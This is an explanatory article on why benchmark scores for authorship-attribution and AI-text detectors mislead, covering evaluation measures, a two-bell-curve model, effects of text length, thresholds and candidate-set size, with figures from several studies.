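# Why benchmark comparisons of authorship and AI-text detectors are unreliable

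## What these detectors do and what a benchmark score measures

Authorship analysis means inferring who wrote a text from the text alone. Programs do this by comparing habits of wording, spelling, punctuation and grammar, and investigators use them on disputed evidence, hijacked accounts and suspected plagiarism. Since large language models began producing fluent prose, people have built related programs to tell machine-written text from human text. Researchers rank all these programs, or detectors, by testing them on benchmarks, which are labelled collections of texts with fixed rules for training, testing and scoring.

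Studies that compare these methods disagree about which is best. Tyo, Dhingra and Lipton (2022), in *On the State of the Art in Authorship Attribution and Authorship Verification*, collected four recent studies that had each named a different best method. Neal, Sundararajan and colleagues (2018), in *Surveying Stylometry Techniques and Applications*, favoured a method built on text compression. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) reports that they had run 14 open-source programs on one corpus of 1,000 authors. A recurrent neural network, which processes a text word by word, won the 2021 contest of PAN, a long-running series of shared tests in this field. The contest used pairs of fan-fiction stories. Bevendorff, Chulvi and colleagues (2021), in *Overview of PAN 2021*, list 16 entries, and the compression method that served as a baseline came 14th. Fabien, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues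 (2020), in *BertAA*, reported the best results so far on blog posts with BERT, a neural language model pre-trained on large amounts of text. Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021), in *The Topic Confusion Task*, tested 13 Guardian columnists and found that BERT did much worse than simple counts of n-grams (short runs of characters or words).

Tyo and colleagues summarise that last study as a win for character n-grams with the rarer words masked. This is a little loose, since the top scores came from n-grams combined with part-of-speech counts and other measures of style. The larger difficulty is that the same name can refer to different programs. *BertAA* and the study by Altakrori and colleagues used different texts, and in each the winning method beat a weak form of the other study's winner. The character n-gram method in *BertAA* used only the 100 most frequent runs of two and three characters,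 and it identified 15.7% of texts by 50 bloggers correctly, against 59.7% for BERT. One of the BERT versions that Altakrori and colleagues tried kept its pre-trained weights frozen and trained only a final layer. It got 33.1% right, against 70.1% for a fuller set of character n-grams.

### Three tasks

Authorship attribution means choosing the author of a text from a list of candidates. The classic case is the *Federalist Papers*, political essays by John Jay, Alexander Hamilton and James Madison. Hamilton and Madison both claimed twelve of the essays, and in 1964 Mosteller and Wallace used the frequencies of common words such as "and" and "to" to decide between the two men (Stamatatos, 2008, *A Survey of Modern Authorship Attribution Methods*). The usual set-up assumes that the true author is on the list. If the true author is missing, the program still names one of the candidates, unless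 its designers have added an answer such as "none of these".

In authorship verification, the program receives two texts, or two sets of texts, and decides whether they have the same author, without a list of candidate authors to choose from. In the PAN contest, a pair might consist of a Harry Potter fan fiction story and a Twilight one, and the program had to decide whether the same fan had written both.

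An AI-text detector classifies a text, such as a student's essay, as written by a person or by a language model. Huang, Chen and Shu (2024) note in *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* that most work treats detection as a choice between these two classes, although there are harder versions, such as naming the particular model or recognising text that a person and a model produced together.

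Verification and AI-text detection have two possible answers, so blind guessing is right half the time when the classes are equally common. With attribution among 50 candidates, it is right one time in 50. Attribution also requires a program to rank the true author above every wrong candidate, including the most similar one, whereas a verification case involves a single comparison.

### How the methods work

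One widely used approach counts character n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters. The words "A more" begin with the 4-grams `A_mo`, `_mor` and `more`, where the underscore stands for a space. The method represents a text by the frequencies of several thousand n-grams, and a simple classifier learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each one for each author. Character n-grams capture word endings, punctuation and common short words, and they tolerate spelling errors. A word count treats the misspelling "simpilstc" as a new word, but the misspelling still shares the 3-grams `sim` and `imp` with "simplistic". Character n-grams also capture subject matter, and they capture more of it as n grows.

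Compression methods rest on the fact that a file shrinks more when its contents are predictable. Join all the known texts of author a into one file xₐ, and let C be the size of a file after compression. For an unknown text x, the program computes

C(xₐ + x) − C(xₐ),

the number of extra bits that x costs once the compressor has already processed a's writing. The candidate with the lowest cost wins. The usual compressor, PPM, predicts each character from the few before it, which makes it in effect a small language model of the author. For verification, a method that *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) describes compresses the two texts separately and then together, turns the three sizes into a measure of dissimilarity, and compares that with a threshold learned from training pairs.

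A fine-tuned classifier starts from a pre-trained network such as BERT. Fabien and colleagues added a layer with one output per author and adjusted all the weights to raise the probability of the correct author. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so Tyo and colleagues split longer texts into blocks and took a majority vote across the blocks, a procedure that can itself affect the score.

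Style embeddings also come from neural networks, but the output is a list of numbers that represents how a text is written. Training moves the embeddings of texts by the same author closer together and those of texts by different authors further apart. The program can then compare texts by measuring the distance between their embeddings, even if their authors were absent from the training data. *STEB* (2026) tests such embeddings on 96 datasets in seven languages and finds that no single model leads throughout.

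Some AI-text detectors don't need labelled training texts. They run a text through a language model and record the probability the model assigns to each word given the words before it. The simplest version averages the logarithms of these probabilities. Language models tend to generate words to which they, or similar models, assign a high probability, so a high average suggests that a machine wrote the text. Someone still has to set the threshold above which a text is classified as machine-written.

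### The measures

All these methods produce numbers, and a measure combines the numbers for a whole test set into one score. Accuracy is the share of texts that the program classifies correctly. It can make a program look better than it is when some authors have many more test texts than others. If one author supplies 90 test texts and another 10, a program that always names the first author reaches 90%. Macro-accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each author, so this program would score 50%. In a test on ten bloggers, the plain version of *BertAA* likewise never recognised certain authors and assigned all their texts to others.

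F1 concerns one class, such as "machine-written". It combines precision, the share of flagged texts that belong to the class, with recall, the share of the class that the program flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a set of essays includes 160 written by a machine, and a detector flags 100 essays as machine-written, 80 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.8 (80 of 100), its recall is 0.5 (80 of 160), and its F1 is about 0.62.

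Accuracy and F1 depend on the score threshold above which a detector says yes, but AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, does not. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means that every positive case scores above every negative one. A school that uses a detector to accuse students has to keep the false-positive rate low, which here is the share of human essays flagged as machine-written. It needs a different measure, one that fixes that rate in advance, often at 1%, and gives the share of machine-written texts that the detector still catches.

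Scores on different tasks are not interchangeable, even when the program and data are the same. Tyo and colleagues trained one BERT-based verifier on texts by 50 bloggers. It reached an AUC of 0.92 at verification and a macro-accuracy of 67% at attribution, where guessing would give 2%.

### Two bell curves

A simple model connects these measures. Suppose a detector's scores for negative cases follow a bell curve, and its scores for positive cases follow another of the same width, shifted to the right. The separation d is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

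Take one random case of each kind and subtract the negative score from the positive one. The difference has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, because the two variances add up. The chance that it exceeds zero is therefore

AUC = Φ(d/√2).

For accuracy with equally common classes, the best threshold lies halfway between the averages, d/2 from each. Each class is then right with the same probability, so

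accuracy = Φ(d/2).

The same detector can get very different scores on three reasonable measures. With d = 2, its AUC is Φ(1.41), or 0.92, and its accuracy is Φ(1), or 84%. To flag only 1% of negative cases, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above their average. The detector then catches Φ(2 − 2.33) of the positive cases, or about 37%.

Real scores need not form bell curves, but the model's predictions are close to the PAN contest results. The winner's AUC of 0.987 corresponds to a separation of about 3.1, which implies an accuracy of 94%. The winner scored 95% on PAN's closest equivalent to accuracy, a variant that gives some credit for leaving hard cases unanswered. The compression baseline's AUC of 0.790 implies a separation of 1.1 and an accuracy of 72%, and the baseline scored 73% on the same measure. Attribution among many candidates requires extending the model, because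 the right candidate has to outscore several wrong ones.

### Scores that are too high and rankings that change

People who distrust benchmarks often conflate two complaints, though a benchmark can have either problem without the other. One is that every method scores higher on the benchmark than it would elsewhere. The other is that the ranking is wrong, so a different dataset would put a different method first.

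Fan fiction is an example of the first complaint. PAN's organisers later warned that near-perfect results on it could make verification look like "an almost solved problem". *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2026) quotes that warning in a survey of the field. It compares the contest's best AUC of 0.99 with results from a 2026 benchmark covering ten languages and 66 genres, where the best of 50 models placed the true author among its first five guesses in only 25.8% of cases. The comparison shows that a high score on one platform and in one genre is weak evidence of performance elsewhere. Because the two figures measure different tasks under different conditions, it does not show how much the first was inflated, nor does it show whether the contest ranked its entrants correctly.

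The two-curve model shows how a benchmark can inflate scores and still rank methods correctly. Suppose method A has a true separation of 2.0 and method B one of 1.5, which gives AUCs of 0.92 and 0.86. If the dataset contains an accidental clue to the right answer that adds 1.0 to both separations, the AUCs rise to 0.98 and 0.96. Both scores are badly inflated, B's by more than ten points, but A is still ahead. The gap has shrunk from nearly seven points to about two, so it may no longer be detectable with a small test set.

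A smaller inflation can reverse the ranking if the two methods are closer together. If A and B have true separations of 2.0 and 1.9, their AUCs are 0.921 and 0.910. If the clue adds 0.2 to B's separation and nothing to A's, perhaps because B counts punctuation and A ignores it, B's AUC rises to 0.931 and B ranks first. This inflation of two points reverses the ranking, while the earlier one of ten points did not. In general, B overtakes A when the dataset adds more to B's separation than to A's and the difference is larger than A's true lead, regardless of how much help both receive.

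Tyo and colleagues ran four verifiers on four datasets, and their results show levels and rankings moving together. The figures are AUCs.

| Method | Fan fiction (PAN 2021) | Amazon reviews | Blogs | Gutenberg books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-grams and related counts | 0.972 | 0.774 | 0.541 | 0.874 |
| Compression (PPM) | 0.792 | 0.649 | 0.623 | 0.851 |
| BERT | 0.971 | 0.894 | 0.920 | 0.962 |
| Recurrent network | 0.969 | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.915 |

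Every method scores lower on Amazon reviews than on fan fiction, and the ranking of methods also changes between datasets. The n-gram program ranks first on fan fiction but last on blogs, behind even the compression model. Its separation falls from 2.7 to 0.15, while BERT's falls only from 2.7 to 2.0. The n-gram program's blog result is close to guessing, which may be due as much to how the program was trained as to the blogs themselves. Even without that result, the ranking would change, because the n-gram program also trails both neural networks on the reviews and the books.

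Even the order in the fan-fiction column could easily change. In the contest itself, the recurrent network beat the best n-gram program by 0.987 to 0.972. When Tyo and colleagues ran a recurrent network of the same family on PAN's data, it scored 0.969 and finished third. The contest entry had extra components for calibrating its scores and declining to answer, which may explain the difference. The top three methods in that column have separations between about 2.64 and 2.70, so a dataset that favoured any one of them by a tenth of a standard deviation could put that method first.

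## Text length: how much evidence a detector is given

On the fan-fiction data, a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation was enough to reorder the three leading verifiers, and text length can change the separation d by whole standard deviations. Each word is a small piece of evidence about who or what wrote a text, so 800 words provide sixteen times as many pieces of evidence as 50 words.

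### The square-root rule

Suppose a detector gives every word a score and averages the scores over the text. Let δ be the difference between the two classes in the average word score, and let σ be the standard deviation of single word scores within a class. Averaging over n words leaves δ as it was. If the words vary independently, it shrinks the scatter from σ to σ/√n, for the same reason that a large opinion poll is more precise than a small one. The separation is the difference divided by the scatter:

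d = δ / (σ/√n) = (δ/σ) × √n.

Four times as much text therefore doubles d. Take a detector with d = 1 at 50 words and apply the two-curve formulas from the previous section:

| Words | d | AUC | Accuracy | Caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.76 | 69% | 9% |
| 200 | 2 | 0.92 | 84% | 37% |
| 800 | 4 | 0.998 | 98% | 95% |

The program is the same in all three rows, but a researcher who tests it on forum comments will conclude that it is nearly useless for accusing anyone, while one who tests it on essays will conclude that the problem is close to solved. The benefit of extra text also depends on the measure. Going from 50 to 200 words raises AUC twice as much as going from 200 to 800, but at a 1% false-positive rate, the first step raises the detection rate by only 28 points and the second raises it by 58.

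### Why real text departs from the rule

Words in real text are not independent. For example, "York" adds little evidence after "New". If neighbouring scores rise and fall together, n words carry only as much evidence as a smaller number, ρn, of independent words. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) simulate a detector in which each token's score keeps 30% of the previous token's deviation from the average. This makes ρ about 0.54, so 200 tokens count as roughly 108. The separation, d, drops by about a quarter at every length, but it still grows with the square root of length, so four times as much text doubles it.

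Growth slows down when the dependence doesn't fade with distance. A text has one topic, one genre and perhaps one editor, and any of these can push all its word scores in the same direction. Averaging cannot remove a shift that every word shares. If such shifts vary between texts with a standard deviation of τ, then

d = δ / √(σ²/n + τ²),

which levels off at δ/τ however long the text becomes. Suppose text-wide shifts make up a tenth of the variance at 50 words in the example above. Then d is 1.75 at 200 words instead of 2, and 2.5 at 800 words instead of 4. The detector catches 58% of the positive cases at 800 words, where the square-root rule promised 95%.

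At the start of a text, the evidence can grow faster than the square-root rule predicts. Janga and Zhan also scored real texts by their average log-probability under GPT-2, an early and fairly small language model. With 10 tokens, the human and machine averages differ by 0.13 and the standard deviations are above 1. With 200 tokens, the averages differ by 0.46 and the standard deviations are below 0.5. Measured in standard deviations, the separation rises about tenfold, from about 0.1 to about 1.0, while the rule predicts a factor of 4.5 for 20 times as many tokens. This is probably because a language model has little context for the opening tokens, so it gives them low probabilities whoever wrote them, and they add mostly noise.

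### How much text the theory requires

Turning the square-root rule around gives a minimum length. Let human texts have an average token score μ₀ with standard deviation σ₀, and machine texts μ₁ with σ₁. Janga and Zhan derive the number of tokens a detector needs as

n* = (1/ρ) × ((z₁σ₀ + z₂σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀))².

Here z₁ reflects the permitted false-positive rate (2.33 for 1%), and z₂ reflects the share of machine texts the detector should catch (0.84 for 80%). In the simulation, both standard deviations are 1 and the averages differ by 0.25, so the formula gives 298 tokens. The simulated detector catches more than 80% of machine texts at 300 tokens, which is consistent with the formula.

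The formula assumes that each token adds the same amount of evidence at every text length, but this isn't true of the GPT-2 scores. With Janga and Zhan's figures for 200 tokens, the formula implies that the log-probability detector needs about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine texts at a 5% false-positive rate. With their figures for 10 tokens, it implies about 6,000. They tested nothing longer than 200 tokens, so both estimates are extrapolations.

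Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, prove a more general result that doesn't assume bell curves or independent tokens. Their test checks whether a particular language model, A, produced a text. The surprise of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that A assigned to it. The expected surprise at each position is the average over all the tokens that could have come next, weighted by A's probabilities. If A produced the text, the actual and expected surprise should nearly agree when averaged over many tokens. The test attributes the text to A if the two averages differ by no more than a tolerance t.

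The proof gets around dependence by looking at the actual surprise minus the expected surprise, given everything written so far. This difference averages zero at every position, whatever came before. Probability theorists call a running sum of such terms a martingale, and its average settles towards zero much as an average of independent terms does. For a text of N tokens that A really produced, the chance that the test misses it is at most

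2 × exp(−N × t² / (c × log K)²),

where K is the size of the vocabulary, c is about 8.2, and t is smaller than c × log K. The error bound therefore falls exponentially with length, and halving the tolerance requires four times as much text. This agrees with the square-root rule. In the two-curve model the error rate falls roughly like exp(−d²/8), and d² is proportional to length.

The bound on false accusations needs two further assumptions. The first, a technical one, is that the probabilities A and the true source assign to a token are either zero or above some fixed minimum. The second, more important one is that for any text A did not write, A's expected surprise under the true source's probabilities differs from its expected surprise under its own by more than a fixed amount, which must be over twice the tolerance. This assumption fails if a person's prose is, on average, exactly as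 predictable to A as A's own output. A longer sample of that prose will not correct a false accusation.

The constants also make the bound far too loose to set a minimum length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a tolerance of 0.5, the bound on missed texts falls to 5% only at about 130,000 tokens, the length of a novel. Even that tolerance is generous, since it is about as large as the gap between human and machine averages in Janga and Zhan's 200-token data. The theorem establishes how errors fall with length, but the minimum length has to be found by experiment.

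Radvand and colleagues also give a limit in the other direction. If two sources draw tokens independently from fixed distributions, the two error rates of any test add up to at least

½ × exp(−N × D),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two distributions differ per token. With D = 0.01, the error rates at 100 tokens sum to at least 18%, and at 500 tokens to at least 0.3%. On a benchmark of 100-token texts from such a pair, part of every program's error would come from the texts themselves, and no better program could remove it.

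Janga and Zhan describe an earlier bound, by Chakraborty and colleagues, that instead gives the number of whole texts from one source that an ideal detector needs to reach a chosen AUC. That would suit an investigation of an account with many posts, but not a check of a single student essay.

In their experiments, Radvand and colleagues needed far less text than their bound suggests. They gave three language models the first 30 tokens of news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories, let the models continue, and scored between 10 and 150 tokens of each continuation. In most cases, 30 to 150 tokens were enough to bring the share of continuations detected at a 1% false-positive rate within two percentage points of the share detected at 150 tokens. News and stories typically needed 20 to 30 tokens and Wikipedia paragraphs 50 to 100, perhaps because a factual paragraph leaves less room for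 choice.

These figures give the text length at which the curve flattens, but the detector may still be unreliable at that length. With 300-token texts, the test still caught only 72% of the Wikipedia-style continuations by Qwen, the largest of the three models. The experiments also scored each text with the model that had produced it, but a teacher with a suspicious essay usually doesn't know which model that would be.

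### How the mix of lengths can decide the ranking

Some detectors benefit more from longer texts than others. Character n-gram frequencies are imprecise in a 50-word text, where most of several thousand n-grams never occur, and become steadier as the text grows. A pre-trained network has already learned patterns of the language, so it can extract more information from a few words, but text beyond BERT's 512-token limit helps only if it is split into blocks.

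Detector A, the program from the first table, is 69% accurate on short texts (50 words) and 98% accurate on long ones (800 words). Detector B is 72% accurate on the short texts and 90% accurate on the long ones. In the two-curve model, B's separation rises from about 1.2 to 2.6 as the texts get longer, while A's rises from 1 to 4. A text-wide shift like the one described above would produce this pattern.

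| Benchmark | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% short, 20% long | 75% | 76% |
| 20% short, 80% long | 92% | 86% |

Detector A scores 69 on short texts and 98 on long ones, while detector B scores 72 and 90. If 80% of the texts in a collection are short, B leads by 75.6 to 74.8. If 80% are long, A leads by 92.2 to 86.4. The order changes where short texts make up about 73% of the collection.

Both rankings are correct for their own mix of text lengths. Readers go wrong when they treat a single overall accuracy as a property of the detector, because it also depends on that mix. If a benchmark's publisher reports accuracy separately for short and long texts, readers can compute the average for the mix they expect to meet.

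### Evidence on authorship

The best-known study of minimum length for attribution is Maciej Eder's *Does Size Matter?* (2015). Eder drew samples of different sizes from literary works and found that attribution became stable at about 2,500 words for Latin prose and about 5,000 for English, German, Polish and Hungarian novels. Success rates differed a good deal between methods, but the minimum length hardly did, so we shouldn't expect the ranking of methods to reverse every time the length changes.

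Eder also found that words picked at random from across a book worked much better than a continuous passage of the same size. This would be expected, because words in the same passage share a scene and a subject and so provide less independent evidence than scattered words.

*GerAV* (Kiefer, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) covers verification on much shorter texts, using over 400,000 labelled pairs of German texts from Twitter and Reddit. Tweets average 34 words, single Reddit posts average just under 70, and Reddit "profiles", which join many posts by one user, average 326. For established methods and for language models given the question in a prompt, F1 rises from about 0.78 at 25 words to almost 1.0 at 900 words.

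This looks far more optimistic than Eder's 5,000 words, but Eder's programs had the harder task of attribution. A profile also combines text written on many occasions, so it resembles Eder's scattered words more than a passage from a novel, though it may reveal which subjects the user often writes about. The slope of the GerAV curve is more informative than its level, because the best established method averages only 0.74 across the test sets, which is below the curve's starting point. The curve must therefore describe an easier part of the benchmark or a stronger selection of methods.

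Kiefer and colleagues also fine-tuned four open language models on the task, and these improved with longer input only if their training data contained long examples. A model trained only on pairs of tweets has not learned to combine evidence over hundreds of words, and testing it on longer texts does not change that. The ranking can therefore depend on the length distributions of both the training set and the test set. A model fine-tuned on short texts and tested on long ones can rank below an untuned model, even though suitable training would have put it ahead.

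### Evidence on AI-text detection

AI-text detectors rank differently on short texts. In *Assessing LLM Text Detection in Educational Contexts*, Gehring and Paaßen (2025) tested detectors on student essays and on essays that language models had written for the same tasks. They cut all the texts at sentence ends to at most 250, 200, 150, 100 or 50 words. Above 100 words, the best detectors were DetectGPT, which compares the probability of a text with that of slightly reworded versions, and its faster successor, Fast-DetectGPT. At 50 words or fewer, the performance of both dropped steeply, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, came first. Ghostbuster, a trained classifier that uses the word probabilities of several weaker language models, began to lose accuracy below 250 words.

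At full length, mostly around 300 words, the AUCs were 0.98 for both DetectGPT versions, 0.95 for RoBERTa and 0.94 for Ghostbuster. Someone who knew only these figures would have picked the wrong program for 50-word answers. This may be because the DetectGPT methods rely on averages over many tokens, while a trained classifier can react to a few telling words.

Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, went down to 25 characters, which is four or five words. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the internal activations of a language model as its input. They tried two versions, one that averages the scores of separate probes for each layer of the network and one that trains a single probe on all layers together. They trained both, and a RoBERTa classifier, afresh at every length on academic abstracts.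 These are some of the AUCs:

| Characters | Layer-averaged probe | Single probe | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.850 | 0.840 | 0.874 |
| 50 | 0.823 | 0.824 | 0.883 |
| 100 | 0.908 | 0.960 | 0.969 |
| 125 | 0.966 | 0.982 | 0.926 |
| 150 | 0.981 | 0.990 | 0.936 |
| 175 | 0.989 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| 400 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

RoBERTa leads up to 100 characters, the probes lead at 125 and 150, and RoBERTa is narrowly ahead again from 175 to 300 (about 50 words). An unlucky RoBERTa training run is probably a better explanation for the probes' lead than text length. RoBERTa's AUC falls from 0.969 to 0.926 when each text becomes 25 characters longer, yet a longer extract cannot contain less evidence than its beginning. RoBERTa's lead at 50 characters is more believable because Gehring and Paaßen also found a fine-tuned RoBERTa ahead on their shortest texts, though they compared it with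 different detectors.

The curve is flatter than the square-root rule predicts. The layer-averaged probe's AUC rises from 0.850 to 0.997 with sixteen times as much text, which corresponds to a rise in separation (d) from about 1.5 to about 3.9. That is a factor of 2.7, while the rule predicts 4. The starting AUC is also surprisingly high, since a detector with d = 1 at 50 words should have an AUC of only 0.59 at five words. Abstracts tend to open with stock phrases, and if people and models prefer different ones, the first few words may be enough to predict the label without indicating much about the rest of the text.

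### One threshold for texts of different lengths

A threshold that suits long texts can produce many false accusations on short ones. If human texts have the same average score at every length, short ones still scatter more widely around it, and more of them end up above the threshold. For a threshold that gives a false-positive rate α at length n₀, Janga and Zhan show that the rate at length n is

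1 − Φ(z × √(n/n₀)),

where z is the threshold's distance above the human average at n₀, in standard deviations. For a rate of 1%, z is 2.33. The same threshold then flags 5% of human texts at half the length and 12% at a quarter.

They tested this on Wikipedia articles, news and Amazon reviews, with machine texts from two open language models. One of their detectors was Binoculars, which compares how surprising a text is to one language model with how surprising that model's predictions are to a closely related one. The false-positive columns in the table below use a single threshold, which they set to flag 5% of human texts 200 tokens long. For the last two columns, they set a separate threshold at each length to flag 5% of human texts of that length.

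| Tokens | False positives, Binoculars | False positives, log-probability | Machine texts caught, Binoculars | Machine texts caught, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 1.0% | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 3.5% | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 3.4% | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 5.8% | 59.1% | 36.3% |

Binoculars' average score for human texts stays constant across lengths, and its false positives multiply on short texts, though not quite to the 36% that the formula predicts for 10 tokens. The log-probability detector produces fewer false positives on short texts. GPT-2 assigns low probabilities to short texts in general, so human scores move away from the threshold as texts get shorter, and the detector misses more machine texts.

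A benchmark that applied the 200-token thresholds to 10-token texts would make the log-probability detector look about thirty times less likely than Binoculars to flag human texts. This difference disappears when each detector has a separate threshold for each length. Both then flag about 5% of human texts, and Binoculars catches more machine texts at every length.

Janga and Zhan set a threshold for each length by ranking a new text among human texts of that length and flagging it only if its score falls in the top 5%. Over 300 random divisions of the data, the average false-positive rate was between 4.9% and 5.0% for every detector and length. The length classes have to be narrow, because with one threshold for everything from 10 to 100 tokens, Binoculars flagged 10.6% of human texts at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100. Matching the length also doesn't correct for differences in genre. At 50 tokens,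 the log-probability threshold for the mixed collection flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia texts and 0.8% of news texts.

A correct false-positive rate doesn't make a detector useful, as the 10-token row shows. Janga and Zhan therefore add a rule for abstaining. For each length, they estimate the share of machine texts that the detector catches. If the upper end of the confidence interval for that share is below a chosen minimum, the program reports that the text is too short to judge. With a minimum of 80%, none of their three detectors gives a verdict at any length up to 200 tokens. With a minimum of 50%, only Binoculars gives one, and only at 200 tokens.

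If a detector abstains on all the short texts, its accuracy is measured only on the long ones, which are easier. That accuracy is comparable with another detector's only if both are scored on the same texts or the benchmark penalizes each abstention.

### Shortened texts and short texts

Gehring and Paaßen, Quaremba and colleagues, and Radvand and colleagues all varied length by using only part of a longer text, which usefully keeps the writer, topic and genre the same. But the first 50 words of an essay are not much like a 50-word tweet. The essay opening introduces a subject in full sentences and breaks off before the argument begins, while the tweet is complete and its writer may have dropped words, invented spellings or added emoji. A language model also writes differently when asked for a tweet than when asked for an essay.

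Under the square-root rule, shortening a text changes n and leaves δ and σ roughly the same, while switching to tweets can change all three. It isn't obvious in advance whether the switch will make attribution easier or harder. A 30-word post may be easier to attribute than 30 words of edited prose if its spelling is eccentric, or harder if it is a formulaic reply.

In results from Quaremba and colleagues, a multilingual version of RoBERTa reached an AUC of 0.95 on English social-media posts and 0.78 on Russian ones, while RoBERTa was perfect on abstracts cut to 400 characters. The texts also differed in genre, language and the models that wrote them, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to the posts being naturally short. It is still a good reason not to predict a detector's score on short posts from its scores on shortened abstracts.

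Even a benchmark built from naturally short texts may leave out the typical ones. Kiefer and colleagues removed all posts under 25 words, although short posts dominate both platforms they studied. They sensibly wanted texts with enough style to compare, but their results provide little evidence about performance on a ten-word tweet.

For *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) sampled human texts evenly from several length ranges and told the language models how long their texts should be. The short machine texts are therefore complete pieces of writing. This also matches the lengths of the human and machine texts, so a detector cannot tell them apart by length alone.

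### Machine-written passages inside long documents

More text helps a detector when one source wrote all of it, but can hurt when the detector has to find machine-written passages in a document that a person partly wrote. Tolstykh and colleagues built such mixed documents in English and Russian and trained two detectors to mark the machine-written passages. The detector based on the larger language model found 84% of them in texts of up to 200 words, but only 15% in texts of 2,000 words or more. Its precision stayed near 95%, so little of what it marked was human writing.

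The evidence about a passage depends on the passage's own length, not the length of the document around it. If a detector averages its scores over the whole document, the human-written part dilutes the signal. If 50 machine-written words would give d = 1 on their own, the separation inside an otherwise human document of n words is √(50/n), which is 0.5 for 200 words and 0.25 for 800. For a passage of fixed size, separation therefore falls with the square root of document length instead of rising with it.

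Searching stretch by stretch avoids the dilution but creates more opportunities for false positives. In the first table, a 200-word text had d = 2, and the detector caught 37% of such texts at a 1% false-positive rate. A 2,000-word document contains ten stretches of that size. To keep the false-positive rate for the whole document at 1%, the detector needs a rate of about 0.1% on each stretch, and it then catches only 14% of machine-written stretches.

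Longer documents in LLMTrace also contain more machine-written passages. With one to five passages in a text, F1 is between 0.85 and 0.89, and with six or more it drops to about 0.75, partly because the detectors merge neighbouring passages into one. That drop is much smaller than the fall in recall, so the number of passages can explain only part of the fall. Training may explain more of it. The dataset puts all texts over 500 words in one length class, and documents of 2,000 words may have been rare among the training examples. That would fit the GerAV result, where fine-tuned models benefited from long texts only after training on them.

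## The number of candidate authors

Longer texts increase the separation d between the scores of right and wrong answers. Adding candidates doesn't change d, but it lowers accuracy at a given d because the true author has to outscore more people.

### The best of the wrong candidates

An attribution program gives every candidate a score for the disputed text and names the one with the highest. Suppose the scores of wrong candidates follow a standard bell curve, and the true author's score follows the same curve shifted up by d. If the true author scores x, a single wrong candidate scores lower with probability Φ(x). If the scores are independent, all N − 1 wrong candidates score lower with probability Φ(x)^(N−1). Averaging over the possible values of x gives the accuracy:

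P = ∫ φ(x − d) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. With two candidates this reduces to Φ(d/√2), the formula for AUC.

For d = 2, accuracy is about 92% with 2 candidates, 67% with 10, 42% with 50 and 12% with 1,000. It falls because the best-scoring wrong candidate tends to score higher in a longer list, even though the average wrong candidate does not. If wrong candidates' scores follow a standard bell curve, the highest of nine averages about 1.5, the highest of 49 about 2.2, and the highest of 999 about 3.2, which is well above the true author's average of 2.

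More text can make up for a larger number of candidates. Keeping 92% accuracy with 1,000 candidates requires a separation of about 4.7, which takes 5.6 times as much text under the square-root rule.

### Experiments that add candidates

In *The effect of author set size and data size in authorship attribution*, Luyckx and Daelemans (2011) varied the number of candidates within three collections of student writing. The largest, PERSONAE, holds 145 Dutch essays of about 1,400 words, each by a different student and all about the same documentary on artificial life. Luyckx and Daelemans cut every essay into ten fragments, trained their program on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each fragment had been tested. For smaller candidate sets, they drew random groups of students and averaged the results. The program stored the training fragments and attributed each test fragment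 to whoever wrote the most similar ones.

The table shows its accuracy with character trigrams (runs of three characters). The last column gives the formula's predictions for d = 1.07, the value that matches the result for two candidates.

| Candidates | Accuracy | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 5 | 51.0% | 52% |
| 10 | 37.6% | 36% |
| 20 | 32.4% | 25% |
| 50 | 17.7% | 14% |
| 100 | 13.0% | 9% |
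| 145 | 10.6% | 7% |

The formula fits well up to ten candidates, but beyond that it predicts accuracies that are too low. Luyckx and Daelemans left their program at its default settings, so the 10.6% at the bottom isn't the highest accuracy possible on these essays. A support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes by the widest possible gap, got 23.8% with the same trigrams and all 145 students.

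Accuracy also fell in the other two collections as candidates were added, but the number of candidates does not explain the difference between these collections. With trigrams, the program correctly attributed 51% of fragments by 13 American students and 44% of fragments by eight Dutch students, although the Dutch collection had about three times as much writing per author. Luyckx and Daelemans suspect that the mix of topics is part of the reason.

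They also found that the features that distinguish authors depend on who the candidates are. For each of two random pairs of students, they listed the 100 trigrams that best told the pair apart, and the two lists shared only about 5% of their entries. A program tuned on a few authors may therefore rely on features that are useless for telling others apart.

Adding candidate authors lowers accuracy more when the texts are short. In *Authorship Attribution through Function Word Adjacency Networks*, Segarra, Eisen and Ribeiro (2014) tested a method that records which common grammatical words tend to follow one another, using nineteenth-century novelists with 100,000 words of known writing each. Going from two candidates to ten lowered accuracy from 98.8% to 94.2% for texts of 25,000 words, and from 84.0% to 57.8% for texts of 1,000 words. A benchmark of long texts can therefore make a method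 look insensitive to the number of candidates, even if adding candidates would make it much less accurate on texts as short as a newspaper column.

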